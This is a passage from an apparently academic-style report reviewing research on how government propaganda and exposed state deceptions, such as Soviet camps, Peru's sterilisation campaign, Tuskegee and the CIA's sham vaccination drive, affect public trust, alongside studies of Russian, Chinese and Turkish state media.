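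It is much harder to say which part of the experience mattered. The older students took part in a mass movement, knew people who suffered in the crackdown, and could compare what they had seen with the official account, which called the movement a revolt against the Party. The last of these is a discovery in the sense used here, but comparing older and younger students cannot isolate its effect. The younger students were not a neutral group, because they arrived at campuses where the authorities had tightened control and, in some places, added political re-education. They received more of the Party's message and less of the competing one, and they trust the government more today.

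Two other studies of Maoist China find lasting distrust, and both concern coercion. Wang (2017), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, finds that people exposed to more state violence in the late 1960s, during the Cultural Revolution, have less trust today in political leaders at every level. Wang argues that people who cannot easily get reliable information settle on trust or distrust as a rule of thumb and keep it. *Social Trust and Political Movement* examines the programme that sent some 16 million or more urban teenagers to the countryside to remake their political outlook through manual labour. It finds that the experience reduced trust in other people among those who went and their children. The programme was partly a persuasion campaign, but it also took teenagers away from their families and schools, which could have damaged their trust even without the ideology.

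### Terror and surveillance

Soviet labour camps let researchers study repression while holding propaganda roughly constant, because people throughout the country lived under the same official ideology. About 20 million people passed through the camps, most of which had closed by 1960. *Stalin and the origins of mistrust* (Nikolova, Popova and Otrachshenko, 2022) maps 474 of the camps and matches their locations with a 2016 survey of 16,415 people in ten former Soviet republics and Mongolia.

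Among people living within 10 kilometres of a former camp, 16.7% said they completely distrusted other people, compared with 14.2% of those living further away. Average trust was 0.11 points lower near the camps on a five-point scale, a difference of just under 4%. The effect faded beyond about 50 kilometres. People near camps also trusted the police, the courts and local authorities less. Brookings' *Past political repression creates long-lasting mistrust*, a summary of the same research, reports that 73% of them had voted in a recent election, compared with 77% elsewhere.

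The evidence suggests that the Soviet state did not build its camps in places that were already distrustful. Russian districts that later had camps were more literate before 1917 than those that did not, and literate places usually have more trust, so the estimate of the camps' effect on trust may be too low. Fear of repression also fits the evidence better than fear of the prisoners, up to a third of whom were ordinary criminals and many of whom settled nearby after their release. Nikolova and colleagues reasoned that fear of criminals would make people rely more on the police and courts, but people near the camps trusted these institutions less.

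Fear made people wary of other people, which was reasonable at the time. The authorities encouraged citizens to report one another, several families often shared a flat, and parents warned children that neighbours might be listening. Those children could pass their distrust on to their own children, so it can outlive everyone who experienced its cause. If the Vietnam War still lowered the trust of Americans born after it, distrust would have to be passed on in a similar way. Nikolova and colleagues also cite a study of East Germany by Lichter and co-authors, who found that more intense spying by the old regime still lowers trust in people and institutions.

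Propaganda as such did not cause this distrust, though deception may have contributed to it. The Soviet state censored prisoners' letters and tried to limit what the public knew about the camps, but people who lived beside a camp could see what the state was hiding. They were in a similar position to East Germans who could watch Western television. Some of their distrust may come from seeing that the state was concealing something, and comparing people by their distance from a camp cannot separate this from the effect of fear.

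### The collapse after 1989

Another argument is that most of the distrust developed after communism fell. In November 2021, 75.6% of people in the European Union were fully vaccinated against Covid-19, compared with 39.6% in Romania and 26.2% in Bulgaria. The Strategist's *Why won't Eastern Europeans get vaccinated?* (2021) attributes the low rates to the breakdown of public trust after communism fell. The recessions that followed were deeper than the Great Depression, and the average formerly communist country took 17 years to return to its earlier level of output.

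Surveys show trust falling well after communist propaganda had stopped. In Poland, the share of people who thought most people could be trusted fell from 31.3% in 1989–92 to 24.1% in 2017–20, and in the Czech Republic it fell from 30.2% to 21.1%. In western Europe the share rose between 1991 and 2007. Trust in political institutions in central and eastern Europe fell by half between 1990 and 2013. The effect of the propaganda should have been strongest at the start and faded as memories did, so these trends are hard to explain by propaganda alone.

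But they do not show that trust was high under communism. The Strategist says it was, relying partly on a 2006 survey in which two-thirds of respondents thought that most people could be trusted before 1989, and only about a third thought so of people in 2006. After 17 hard years, respondents may have remembered the past too kindly. Measuring the fall in institutional trust from 1990 has a different flaw. Hopes were unusually high then, and many citizens were judging governments they had just helped to bring in, so trust would probably have fallen anyway.

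Compulsion makes trust in the earlier period even harder to judge. *From Confidence to Coverage* notes that vaccination coverage in the region was at or above 95% in the last years of communism and the first years afterwards. When the state stopped effectively compelling people, vaccination came to depend on trust that governments had never had to earn. If so, many citizens may have lost very little trust after 1989 and instead become free to act on distrust they already had.

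Pop-Eleches and Tucker tried to measure how much of the region's distrust the bad times explain, using surveys of 124,205 people between 1989 and 2004 that rated confidence in political parties from 0 to 3. People in formerly communist countries gave ratings about 0.13 lower on average than people elsewhere. After adjusting for wealth, education and similar differences, the gap was wider, at 0.24 in the mid-1990s and 0.34 around 2000. Also adjusting for inflation, growth and unemployment narrowed it by about a quarter in both periods. Adjusting for the quality of democracy as well still left a gap.

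*The Myth of the Post-Communist Citizen* (Epperly 2019) uses surveys from 2002 to 2010 and compares only eastern and western Europe. It finds no evidence that communist legacies explain the lower political trust in the east, and attributes it to institutions that perform badly. This conclusion depends partly on what counts as a legacy. If communism left behind obsolete factories and unreliable courts, the poor performance is itself inherited, and Pop-Eleches and Tucker count it as one of the ways the past can affect the present. The distinction hardly matters for the question of how much propaganda reduces trust, because people who distrust a court for taking bribes are judging the court, whoever is to blame for its condition.

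### What is left for propaganda

If propaganda wore away trust year after year, people who lived under it for longer should trust less. Three of the studies tested whether length of exposure made a difference, and they disagree:

| Study | What it measured | Effect of more years under communism |
|---|---|---|
| Costa-Font and colleagues | Trust in vaccines | Lower trust |
| Berniell and colleagues | Covid-19 vaccination among older Germans | No difference |
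| Pop-Eleches and Tucker | Confidence in political parties | Higher confidence |

Costa-Font and colleagues found that the effect grew with the years people had spent under communism, and they argue that communism itself caused it, not the transition to free markets. Their finding doesn't rule out the transition, because years under communism nearly equal a person's age at the collapse, and older workers may have had more to lose. The German result is weak evidence in the other direction, because everybody in that sample was born by 1967. Nearly all the easterners therefore had at least two decades of exposure, which left little difference in exposure to compare.

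The finding on political parties is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that propaganda breeds distrust. It held when Pop-Eleches and Tucker compared individuals within the formerly communist countries, and a similar pattern appeared between countries. After they adjusted for economic conditions and institutions, the shortfall in confidence was clear in eastern Europe, where communism had lasted about four decades, but small and statistically uncertain in the republics that had been Soviet since before the Second World War. Those republics had the longest exposure to propaganda of any countries in the data. This counts against distrust simply building up with exposure, but it does not prove that propaganda built trust, because people there may have been more used to deferring to authority, or less free to criticise it even in 2004.

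No study described here varies propaganda while keeping everything else the same, so none can measure how much of the lasting distrust it caused. Its effect could even be larger than the 8-point German gap. Compulsory vaccination left easterners more willing to accept familiar vaccines, and if some of that habit carried over to the new vaccine, it would have hidden part of the distrust. Reviews of the subject tend not to address the problem. *Public Health Communication Challenges in Eastern Europe and Central Asia*, for example, traces reluctance to vaccinate to "historical governance practices", which could mean lying, terror or incompetence.

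The distrust may not divide into a share caused by propaganda and a share caused by poor living conditions. Empty shops would have annoyed people under any government, and newspaper reports of record harvests would have done little harm if the shops had been full. People felt contempt because they read those reports while queuing for goods. In the terms of the reputation model, communist citizens learned the truth about consumer goods every day and the truth about the camps much more slowly. If propaganda does its damage by contradicting a bad reality, comparisons that try to hold that reality constant will understate the damage, and comparisons that let it vary will attribute too much distrust to propaganda.

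### When indoctrination lasts

Many people came to believe what the state taught them and went on believing it. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches (2020), in *Dictators and Their Subjects*, write that people indoctrinated by an authoritarian state may internalise its doctrine, withdraw from politics, or reject the doctrine and embrace the opposite. All three responses can occur in one country, which helps explain why research on the lasting effects of indoctrination has produced contradictory results.

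There is good evidence that people internalised official views. In formerly communist countries, people with more personal exposure to communism are more likely to combine left-wing views with authoritarian ones. People who spent their formative years under any kind of authoritarian regime are more nostalgic for it and less satisfied with democracy. These attitudes match what the old regimes wanted their citizens to think, and they persist years after people stopped being punished for thinking otherwise.

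This changes how to read the distrust in the region's polls. A Bulgarian pensioner who says in 2015 that the government can't be trusted may have concluded from decades of false reports that all governments lie. But the pensioner may instead have believed much of what the old government taught, including that the state should guarantee everyone a job and that capitalists are thieves, and may judge the new government by that standard. The interviewer would hear the same answer in both cases, but in the second the propaganda worked, and the government that came afterwards lost trust because of it.

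How long such beliefs last depends partly on when people form them. Political scientists have traditionally thought that attitudes settle in youth and change little later. On that view, somebody who was 15 in 1989 will carry the lessons of a communist school into the 2050s. Pop-Eleches and Tucker have since found signs that adults keep absorbing a regime's values, perhaps more strongly than the young, which would mean that a new government can change adults' minds too. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches expect the old beliefs to last longest where family and workplace reinforced them, and where the new rulers either lack a very different message or govern no better than the old ones.

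Other sources of authority could weaken indoctrination while it was happening. In Poland, the Catholic Church offered a competing education and worldview. Communist ideas took hold less firmly among women than among men in the region. The most likely reason Pop-Eleches and Tucker found was that women went to church more.

Dinas and Northmore-Ball found that people in countries with a recent right-wing dictatorship tended to lean left afterwards, apparently in reaction. The more heavily a dictatorship, left or right, had relied on repression, the more its citizens rejected its ideology.

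## Distrust that spreads to medicine and public services

People who catch a ministry lying about one subject may distrust it only on that subject, or they may also come to distrust services that never deceived them. People who lived under Soviet-style communism trust vaccines slightly less, which may be an example of this kind of spread, but their governments told so many falsehoods over so many years that nobody can trace the distrust to any single one. Economists have studied single deceptions in Peru, the United States and Pakistan that became public at a known time, and measured how people used doctors and clinics afterwards.

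### Why medicine shows spillover best

The reputation model can be extended to show how distrust spreads from one ministry to another. In the worked example, one discovered falsehood lowered citizens' belief that a ministry was candid from 80% to 31%. Suppose they had also thought a second ministry 80% likely to be candid, and see an even chance that the same people run both. If the same people do, belief in the second ministry's candor should also fall to 31%. If not, the falsehood is no evidence about the second ministry, and belief should stay at 80%. The average is about 55%, so belief in the second ministry's candor falls by about 25 points even though it has said nothing false. Citizens who were sure that different people ran the two ministries would not trust the second any less.

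Medicine is a good place to look for losses of trust because patients can rarely check what a doctor tells them. A parent whose vaccinated child stays healthy learns almost nothing about the vaccine, since where most children have had it, an unvaccinated child would probably have stayed healthy too. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann give this as the reason damage to a vaccine's reputation can be so serious. Parents have to rely on whoever recommends the vaccine, and an honest clinic has few ways to prove its honesty. Medicine is also useful to study because household surveys record what people did, such as whether a woman gave birth at home or a child had a measles vaccine.

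The studies all use difference-in-differences, the subtraction that defines a trust cost. They compare people whom a discovery should have affected strongly with people whom it should have affected weakly, so if the news made everyone in the country a little warier of doctors, the estimates would not capture that effect.

### Peru's sterilisation campaign

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990, dissolved Congress in 1992 and gained control of much of the press and the courts. After his re-election in 1995, his government made family planning central to its fight against poverty. Public clinics began sterilising people for free, and doctors lost the right to refuse. Mobile teams held well-advertised "health festivals" in poor rural areas. León-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernández Bazán (2025) put the number of women sterilised at more than 260,000 in *Policymaking, trust, and the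 demand for public services*.

Staff worked to targets. In August 1997 the health minister reported to Fujimori that staff had carried out 64,831 operations in seven months, 43% of the year's goal of 150,000. The following January the deputy health minister told a newspaper that the ministry set no goals for the programme. Women told investigators that staff had not explained that the operation was permanent, or had threatened to withhold public benefits if the women refused. Some families were also offered money or food, according to N-IUSSP, an online magazine about population research.

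The festivals and their advertising were a persuasion campaign, which became propaganda wherever staff did not mention that the operation was irreversible. Threats and operations without consent went well beyond persuasion, so not all of the distrust that followed can be attributed to persuasion.

In 1998 a women's rights organisation publicly accused the programme of forced sterilisation, but the Peruvian press rarely covered such complaints. Fujimori fled the country in November 2000. In September 2001 a newly elected government announced an investigation, and in 2002 the head of a congressional inquiry filed charges against Fujimori and three of his health ministers.

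León-Ciliotta and colleagues used a register of victims that the Justice Ministry opened in 2015 to locate the abuses. By August 2021 it listed 6,794 women from 378 of Peru's 1,874 municipalities. The register probably misses most victims, but its cases match when and where national health surveys show a surge of sterilisations in public clinics. The researchers compared municipalities with and without registered victims, before and after 2001, using surveys of about 330,000 women between 1991 and 2017. The two groups had similar trends in the surveys taken before the disclosure.

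| Outcome after 2001 | Municipalities with victims compared with others | The same, letting places that differed in 1993 follow different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Women using contraception | −4.7 points | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Index of care in pregnancy and childbirth | −0.12 standard deviations | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| Index of children's health | −0.05 standard deviations | −0.05 |

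The last column matters because the campaign had concentrated on poor, rural places with high birth rates. When León-Ciliotta and colleagues allowed trends to differ by places' birth rate, indigenous population and employment in 1993, most of the fall in contraception and maternity care disappeared. When they used the number of victims instead of a simple yes or no, some of the fall remained, but it was less than half its original size. Some loss of demand for these services is therefore likely, though the headline figures probably overstate it.

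The gap lasted for at least 17 years, and it grew. The main estimates imply that in a municipality with 18 registered victims, about the average among those with any, contraceptive use was 3 points lower in 2004 and 8 points lower in 2017 than it would otherwise have been. Court cases and the register kept the scandal in the news, which may be why distrust did not fade. The gap could also have widened because the targeted places were developing more slowly, which is another reason to prefer the smaller estimates.

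Parents in the affected places still sought medical care, but less often from public facilities. Among children who had recently been ill, the share whose parents took them to a public facility fell by 6.3 percentage points, and the share taken to a private one rose by 3.3 points. The number of public clinics and nurses per person had not fallen more than elsewhere, so a shortage does not explain the switch. Vaccination against measles, polio and diphtheria hardly changed. Fewer children had the tuberculosis vaccine, but babies usually receive it soon after birth, so the drop may only reflect the rise in home births.

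Surveys of political attitudes between 1996 and 2018 also show where the distrust went. For a municipality with 18 registered victims, the estimates that León-Ciliotta and colleagues report imply these changes compared with a municipality that had none:

| Institution | Rise in the share who mistrust it, in percentage points | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 16 | Yes |
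| Judiciary | 11 | Borderline |
| Government | 9 | Borderline |
| President | 7 | No |
| Political parties | 6 | No |
| Congress | 5 | No |
| Armed forces | 3 | No |
| Police | 0 | No |
| Church | −1 | No |

León-Ciliotta and colleagues conclude that people lost trust in the bodies that ran the programme or failed to punish those responsible, rather than in institutions generally. The contrast between the public administration and the police or the church supports this conclusion. The evidence for a difference between the judiciary and the president is much weaker, because the two estimates are too close and too uncertain to tell apart.

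News of the war against the Shining Path guerrillas probably did not cause the distrust. Evidence of abuses during the war also became public after Fujimori fell, along with evidence of his corruption, and the war had hit the poor Quechua-speaking highlands hardest, where many of the sterilisations took place. If news of the war had caused the distrust, people there should have become much more suspicious of the army, and they did not.

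### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn how the disease progressed untreated (Claudio 2007, *Environmental Justice*). Staff led the men to believe they were being treated for "bad blood", and one letter offered a painful spinal tap as their "last chance" for a second examination. By the mid-1940s penicillin was the standard cure. *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White 2020) notes that some of the men did receive penicillin and that Black-run institutions, including a local hospital, helped to coordinate the research. An Associated Press journalist exposed the study in 1972.

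Officials in this case lied to a few hundred men but were not trying to change what the public believed, so it was not mass persuasion. But it can show whether people lose trust when they learn that officials deceived somebody like them.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, compared Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men and with Black women, before and after 1972. They then checked whether the gaps had widened more near Tuskegee than far away, which removes the effect of anything that changed for all older Black men across the country, such as national health programmes.

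Alsan and Wanamaker found that after the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed, living one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee reduced older Black men's contacts with doctors by 1.29 a year relative to white men and by 0.97 relative to Black women, a fall of 20% to 30% from the average before the disclosure. Deaths rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. They estimated that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, roughly 35% of the life expectancy gap between Black and white men in 1980.

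The geographical pattern seems to be specific to Tuskegee. When Alsan and Wanamaker repeated the calculation with other places as the centre, the effect was smaller in 92% to 98% of cases. In a 1998 survey, they also found that mistrust of doctors varied with distance from Tuskegee in the same way. But without a similar survey from before 1972, they can't show that the disclosure created this pattern. Their estimates for health care and deaths cover the short and medium term, and they acknowledge that lasting effects are harder to identify.

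*The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, an article in Econ Journal Watch, re-examines the data behind the finding on deaths and concludes that the original analysis rests on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods. It accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust among Black Americans, but finds no credible evidence that the study raised Black men's mortality.

McConnell (2023) also warns that a difference-in-differences estimate can change sign when researchers use logarithms, which compare proportional changes instead of absolute ones. Suppose that deaths per 1,000 fall from 40 to 35 among Black men and from 20 to 16 among white men. The drop is larger for Black men in absolute terms (5 deaths against 4) but smaller in proportion (12.5% against 20%). Alsan and Wanamaker measured mortality in logarithms, and older Black men did have higher death rates than white men.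 Comparing places near and far from Tuskegee avoids the problem only if the starting gap between Black and white men was similar in both. Their result for visits to doctors is safer, because they reported it as a number of visits.

The link from distrust to death is also indirect, since men would have to avoid doctors because of the news and then die of chronic illnesses that a doctor could have treated, all within a few years. The fall in doctor visits is more believable and more relevant to spillover.

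The evidence that this distrust also keeps Black Americans out of medical research is less clear. *Trust and Biomedical Research Engagement of Minority and Under-Represented Communities in Mississippi* cites a study by Thetford and colleagues that found African Americans as open to taking part as white people. It also cites interviews in which participants who knew about Tuskegee called their lack of trust a major obstacle. People may be willing to take part in principle but still refuse when a particular hospital asks.

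### The CIA's sham vaccination drive

In 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To confirm this, it organised a fake vaccination campaign in the city to obtain DNA from the children in the compound. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and in July the *Guardian* revealed the ruse and a Pakistani doctor's part in it.

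The Pakistani Taliban, an armed Islamist movement, had campaigned against vaccines since the early 2000s. They now issued religious edicts accusing health workers of spying for the United States and linking polio vaccination to a plot to sterilise Muslim girls. Scientific American reported that villagers near the Afghan border had chased away genuine vaccinators as spies. It also reported that Taliban commanders had cited the ruse when they banned polio vaccination in parts of the country.

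The Pakistani case fits this report's subject least well, because a foreign state ran the deception to collect DNA rather than to change public opinion. Its effects are easier to isolate, though, because Pakistanis learned of the ruse in a particular month, with no change of government at the time.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after the July 2011 disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties at the 2008 election. They expected parents in the more Islamist districts to be more likely to believe the Taliban. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to districts with little (the 10th). The two sets of districts had not been diverging before the disclosure, and the number of vaccination drives and the children they targeted changed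 similarly in both afterwards. The comparison gives a good measure of the size of the drop, but not of how many years the distrust lasted.

Distrust spread beyond vaccines. Parents in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to consult formal health workers when a child was ill. Vaccination fell more for girls, as one would expect if parents believed the rumour about sterilisation. It also fell more where more people got their news from religious leaders and supported the Taliban.

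The ruse and the Taliban's messages both contributed to this result, and the study can't separate their effects. The Taliban had been calling vaccinators spies for years without proof, and the CIA gave them a real case. The discovery therefore made health workers less credible and their accusers more so. It might have done much less harm if no organised group had been ready to use it.

### What limits the spread

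People may react more strongly when they resemble the victims. Alsan and Wanamaker found that doctor visits fell most among Black men with less education and income, who had most in common with the men in the study. An early draft of their paper reported that veterans and women seemed less affected, perhaps because they had more experience of medical care. The reputation model would explain this, since one scandal should change people's views less after years of decent treatment.

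Peru does not fit this pattern. Of the registered victims, 48% spoke Quechua, yet contraceptive use did not fall among Quechua-speaking women in the affected places. The effects came almost entirely from municipalities where Fujimori's party had won more than about 26% of the vote in the 1998 local elections. León-Ciliotta and colleagues attribute this to disappointment among his supporters. Like Republicans during Watergate, they had more trust to lose, whereas many Quechua speakers may already have expected little from the state.

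The distrust in Peru reached beyond the victims. León-Ciliotta and colleagues found the same results after excluding women who had been sterilised. They also argue that women too young to have been targets reacted just as strongly, but their estimate for this group is far too imprecise to support that claim.

Some people avoided health services after a state deception even when they could blame a particular leader or agency. Peruvians could blame Fujimori, and his party's share of the vote fell by about 5 points more in a municipality with 18 registered victims than in one with none. Yet people in the affected municipalities were still using public maternity care less in 2017, after several changes of president. Pakistanis could blame the CIA, a foreign agency, but some still turned away from their own country's health workers. In both countries the deception had depended on local medical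 staff, so patients had reason to doubt other staff even after the person who gave the orders had gone. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither study compares a scandal that had an obvious culprit with one that didn't.

The clearest limit on how far distrust spreads is whether people see institutions as separate. Peruvian parents who avoided public clinics used private ones more, and mistrust of the police and the church did not rise. The extended reputation model predicts this when citizens can tell who runs what. In Pakistan, the Taliban tried to erase these distinctions by presenting spies, doctors and polio workers as part of one plot. Peru had no comparable movement telling parents that the measles vaccine belonged to the sterilisation campaign, and most childhood vaccination there held up.

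## Propaganda that keeps or raises trust

Researchers studied Peru, Tuskegee and Abbottabad because a deception had come to light and done harm. Other governments mislead their citizens for decades and stay popular. *How Propaganda Works* (Shirikov, 2022) used surveys from many countries and found that, on average, people in non-democracies trust the press and television more than people in democracies do. If persuasion campaigns usually caused lasting distrust, people should trust the media least where the state controls them most. Supporters of ruling parties also trust the media more than other citizens do, and this link is much stronger in autocracies.

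Some of these people probably gave the answer they thought was safe, and autocracies differ from democracies in many ways besides their media. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general rule that propaganda destroys trust.

### State media that agree with their audience

Anton Shirikov, a political scientist and former journalist in Russia, explains the pattern with the concept of *affirmation propaganda*. A ruler with many supporters has little need to convert opponents, so state media can focus on telling supporters what they already believe. Supporters hear their own opinions on the news and conclude that the channel is accurate and on their side. Independent outlets contradict those opinions, so supporters consider them unreliable and see no reason to consult them.

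A variation on the reputation model produces the same result. Suppose a viewer is 90% sure that the West is hostile to Russia, and thinks any outlet is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable outlet gets such questions right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. When a state channel reports that the West is hostile, the viewer's belief that the channel is reliable rises from 50% to 62%. When an independent website reports the opposite, the viewer's belief that the website is reliable falls from 50% to 26%. After the same two reports, a viewer who was 90% sure that the West was friendly would trust the website more and the channel less. A false report can therefore make an outlet more credible to people who already believe the falsehood.

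According to Shirikov (2022), in *Rethinking Propaganda*, Russian state media dwelt on the hardships of the 1990s, the country's lost standing in the world, the hostility of the West and victory in the Second World War. He tested the theory with three surveys. The largest, in May and June 2020, was an online quiz in which about 15,600 Russians judged whether headlines were true. Vladimir Putin's supporters were 11 percentage points more likely than his critics to believe stories favourable to Russia or hostile to the West and Ukraine, and 18 points less likely to believe critical ones. Four of the stories show how selective the supporters were:

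| Story | True? | Putin supporters who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| California has banned the words "husband" and "wife" | No | 73% |
| Pope Francis has given Putin a medal awarded once a century | No | 23% |
| Putin has given himself lifelong immunity from prosecution | Yes | 16% |
| Ukraine's economy has been growing faster than Russia's | Yes | 14% |

The medal story flattered Putin, but most of his supporters rejected it. Shirikov argues that they rejected it because it did not draw on anything they deeply believed, whereas the California story confirmed their view of American morals.

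The quiz also randomly assigned each story the name and logo of a state or independent outlet. Supporters were 2 to 3 points more likely to believe a story with a state label, a small effect, but it is surprising that the label helped at all. When the story was critical of Russia, the advantage disappeared among Putin's strongest supporters. That fits the idea that state media lose credibility with their own audience by becoming more balanced, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. A smaller experiment, within a nationally representative survey of 1,608 adults in 2019, also found that supporters trusted state sources more.

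Many of Putin's supporters trusted state news even though they knew it was biased. In a survey of about 2,100 people, 58% of his supporters accepted that Channel One, a leading television station, was not independent of the authorities, and 89% of those still called its coverage mostly accurate. Ignorance of the alternatives was not the main reason for this trust, since almost 60% of his supporters had heard of at least one independent news organisation. In a "blind taste test" reported in *Preferring Propaganda* (Blum, 2023), regular viewers of state news preferred its content to that of independent outlets even when they did not know the source.

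Fear can't easily explain why Shirikov's respondents believed one flattering falsehood and rejected another, though it could have inflated the approval they expressed. Gehlbach and colleagues' list experiments also suggest that Putin's support was lower than the polls showed but still substantial. It is harder to tell whether the support or the propaganda came first. Shirikov notes that Putin was already popular in 2000, when the state's control of the media was fairly weak. By 2020, though, his supporters had been exposed to state television for twenty years, and it may have strengthened the beliefs that it later seemed only to repeat.

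A government can't always use this kind of trust for other purposes. Russian state media drew on it to justify the war in Ukraine, presenting the war as another fight against Nazis. But the government has often struggled to win support for unpopular measures, such as Covid-19 restrictions. The trust also depends on the ruler's popularity. Shirikov, in *Russians live in a propaganda bubble*, warned that if support for the regime crumbled, the power of state media would too. His surveys date from before the full-scale invasion of 2022, so they can't show whether the trust survived heavy losses.

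### Lies that persuade nobody

Affirmation propaganda works because its audience believes it, but the political scientist Andrew Little doubts that most propaganda persuades anyone. His 2018 paper *Fake News, Propaganda, and Lies Can Be Pervasive*, which is mainly about the United States, starts from how much people already know about important political subjects. If someone's opinion of a president is the average of 500 equally informative reports, one more report that is 5 points more favourable than that average on a ten-point scale would move the opinion by about a hundredth of a point.

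People also allow for bias. If they know that official claims run 3 points too high, they subtract 3. The government then has to keep exaggerating, because people would subtract 3 from an honest report too and think things were worse than they are. Argentine households made roughly this correction to official inflation figures. A lie that people already correct for can't reduce trust in the government much further, but this may only mean that the government lost the trust earlier.

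Little gives several reasons why propaganda continues anyway. A leader can test subordinates' loyalty by seeing who will repeat an absurd claim. Ordinary people may go along with claims that they think their group believes, and some are cheering for their side. When shown photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations, 15% of Trump's voters picked the wrong crowd as the larger one, although the difference was obvious. In other research that Little cites, the gap between the answers of different parties' supporters shrank substantially when people had an incentive to answer correctly. Some of Shirikov's respondents may also have been cheering, although he presented his survey as a test of skill partly to discourage this.

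If Little is right, many propaganda campaigns do not reduce trust. But his argument is strongest for single messages on familiar subjects from sources people know to be biased. He accepts that people may be easier to persuade on new issues, and that heavy exposure to partisan television has changed how Americans vote. Communist schooling, which went on for years and covered nearly everything, left some people with beliefs that outlasted the regimes.

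The economist Konstantin Sonin argues that a ruler can benefit even from a lie that everybody recognises. Soviet elections offered a single candidate, and officials reported 99.9% turnout and 99.9% support. In *The Reverse Cargo Cult*, Sonin (2025) explains the effect of these elections with a story about his father, who visited the American National Exhibition in Moscow in 1959, when he was 17. The exhibition included a "typical" American kitchen with a dishwasher and a refrigerator. The Soviet display had similar appliances, which many visitors had never seen before. Sonin's father and many others knew that the Soviet display was a sham, so they assumed that the American kitchen was one too.

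In Sonin's model, citizens can see that conditions at home are bad and must decide whether replacing their ruler is worth it. They don't know how many politicians are competent or honest, but they assume politicians everywhere are much alike. When their ruler tells them life is good, they become more suspicious of politicians in general, so they also doubt a foreign leader who reports that her country is thriving. They therefore learn little about whether better leaders exist.

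Suppose citizens think it equally likely that 90% or 10% of politicians are honest, and equally likely that 60% or 20% are competent. They also know that dishonest politicians always claim success. At first, they put the chance that a new leader would be competent at 40%. Bad conditions at home lower it to 33%. If the ruler admits the problem and a foreign leader then reports success, the chance returns to 40%. If the ruler lies, the same report raises it to only 34%. Citizens who want at least a 37% chance of a competent successor would replace the honest ruler and keep the liar.

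The lie works in this example only because the citizens care about competence, do not punish dishonesty for its own sake, and have no independent way to check the foreign leader's report. East Germans who could watch Western television had an independent source, and they turned against their own state news in 1989.

Sonin's evidence that rulers think this way is indirect. He cites a study of more than 100,000 Russian newspaper articles, which found that the press mentioned the United States more often, and usually unfavourably, in the month after an economic downturn. Editors may have wanted readers to think life was no better elsewhere, or they may only have wanted to change the subject. Neither the study nor the kitchen story shows what most citizens concluded.

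The model also supports part of the pessimistic argument. Sonin's ruler survives by destroying trust so widely that citizens distrust even foreign governments. If citizens keep believing that all politicians lie, they will also distrust an honest government that takes over later.

### Propaganda as a show of strength

Haifeng Huang's study of students on Chinese propaganda courses suggests that messages that do not persuade can also benefit a government by making it look too strong to oppose. Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post about the study, reports that the courses were compulsory and unpopular, and that only 8% of students said they studied for them even somewhat actively. Huang measured exposure by how much of the material students remembered. Among students with similar academic standing, those who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government,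 but they were less willing to join in dissent.

Better students might simply be better at judging the government's strength. A reply below the post, signed "HF" and probably by Huang, says the comparison already controlled for academic standing. But the comparison could not control for everything that makes some students listen more closely than others.

A later experiment avoided this problem by choosing at random who saw the propaganda. In April 2016, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-working website for *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*. Some read a gushing poem about President Xi Jinping's tour of state media offices, some read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party, and some read a report that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed the state broadcaster's New Year gala. A control group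 read none of these.

On average, people who read propaganda scored 0.19 points lower than the control group on a 0-to-5 index of attitudes to the country and its government. Their interest in moving abroad rose by about 5 points out of 100, and their willingness to join a protest fell by about 7. The poem worsened attitudes the most, while the gala report had no clear effect on them. No group that Huang examined became more favourable to the government, not even people who began with more national pride.

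Shirikov's findings look different from Huang's partly because Russian state media told supporters what they wanted to hear, whereas Huang deliberately chose crude messages. Huang's participants were also younger and better educated than most Chinese people. Governments can make propaganda more entertaining, but Zhang and Liu find in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* that this leads audiences in China to disengage.

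Huang expects crude propaganda to protect a government in the short term and weaken it later, especially if its power or unity falters. His experiment could not test this because it measured opinions minutes after people read the messages. A 2018 experiment with 895 Chinese internet users offers some support. Propaganda led participants to think that other people were less willing to protest, which made them less willing themselves. Such a deterrent could fail suddenly, because people would learn from the first large crowd that they had misjudged one another.

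Researchers tested government propaganda videos in two online experiments in Turkey, which has real opposition parties but unfair elections. The first experiment had 2,312 participants in late 2022, and the second had 3,974 during the 2023 election campaign. Participants said how likely they were to vote for President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then watched either a three-minute government video or a nature slideshow. One government video celebrated national unity from the battle of Gallipoli to the failed coup of 2016. The other, used only in 2023, was a march about medieval and Ottoman glories.

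Both videos increased the sense of belonging to society among Erdoğan's supporters by about 0.4 standard deviations. His opponents became angrier, by 0.45 to 0.5 standard deviations, and more anxious. Their sense of belonging also rose, perhaps because the patriotic history appealed to some of them. In 2022, the video reduced opponents' willingness to protest against the government by 0.22 standard deviations and made supporters more willing to post in its favour. During the campaign, the video still upset opponents but no longer clearly deterred them from protesting. They may have been less afraid once they could see how many others opposed the government.

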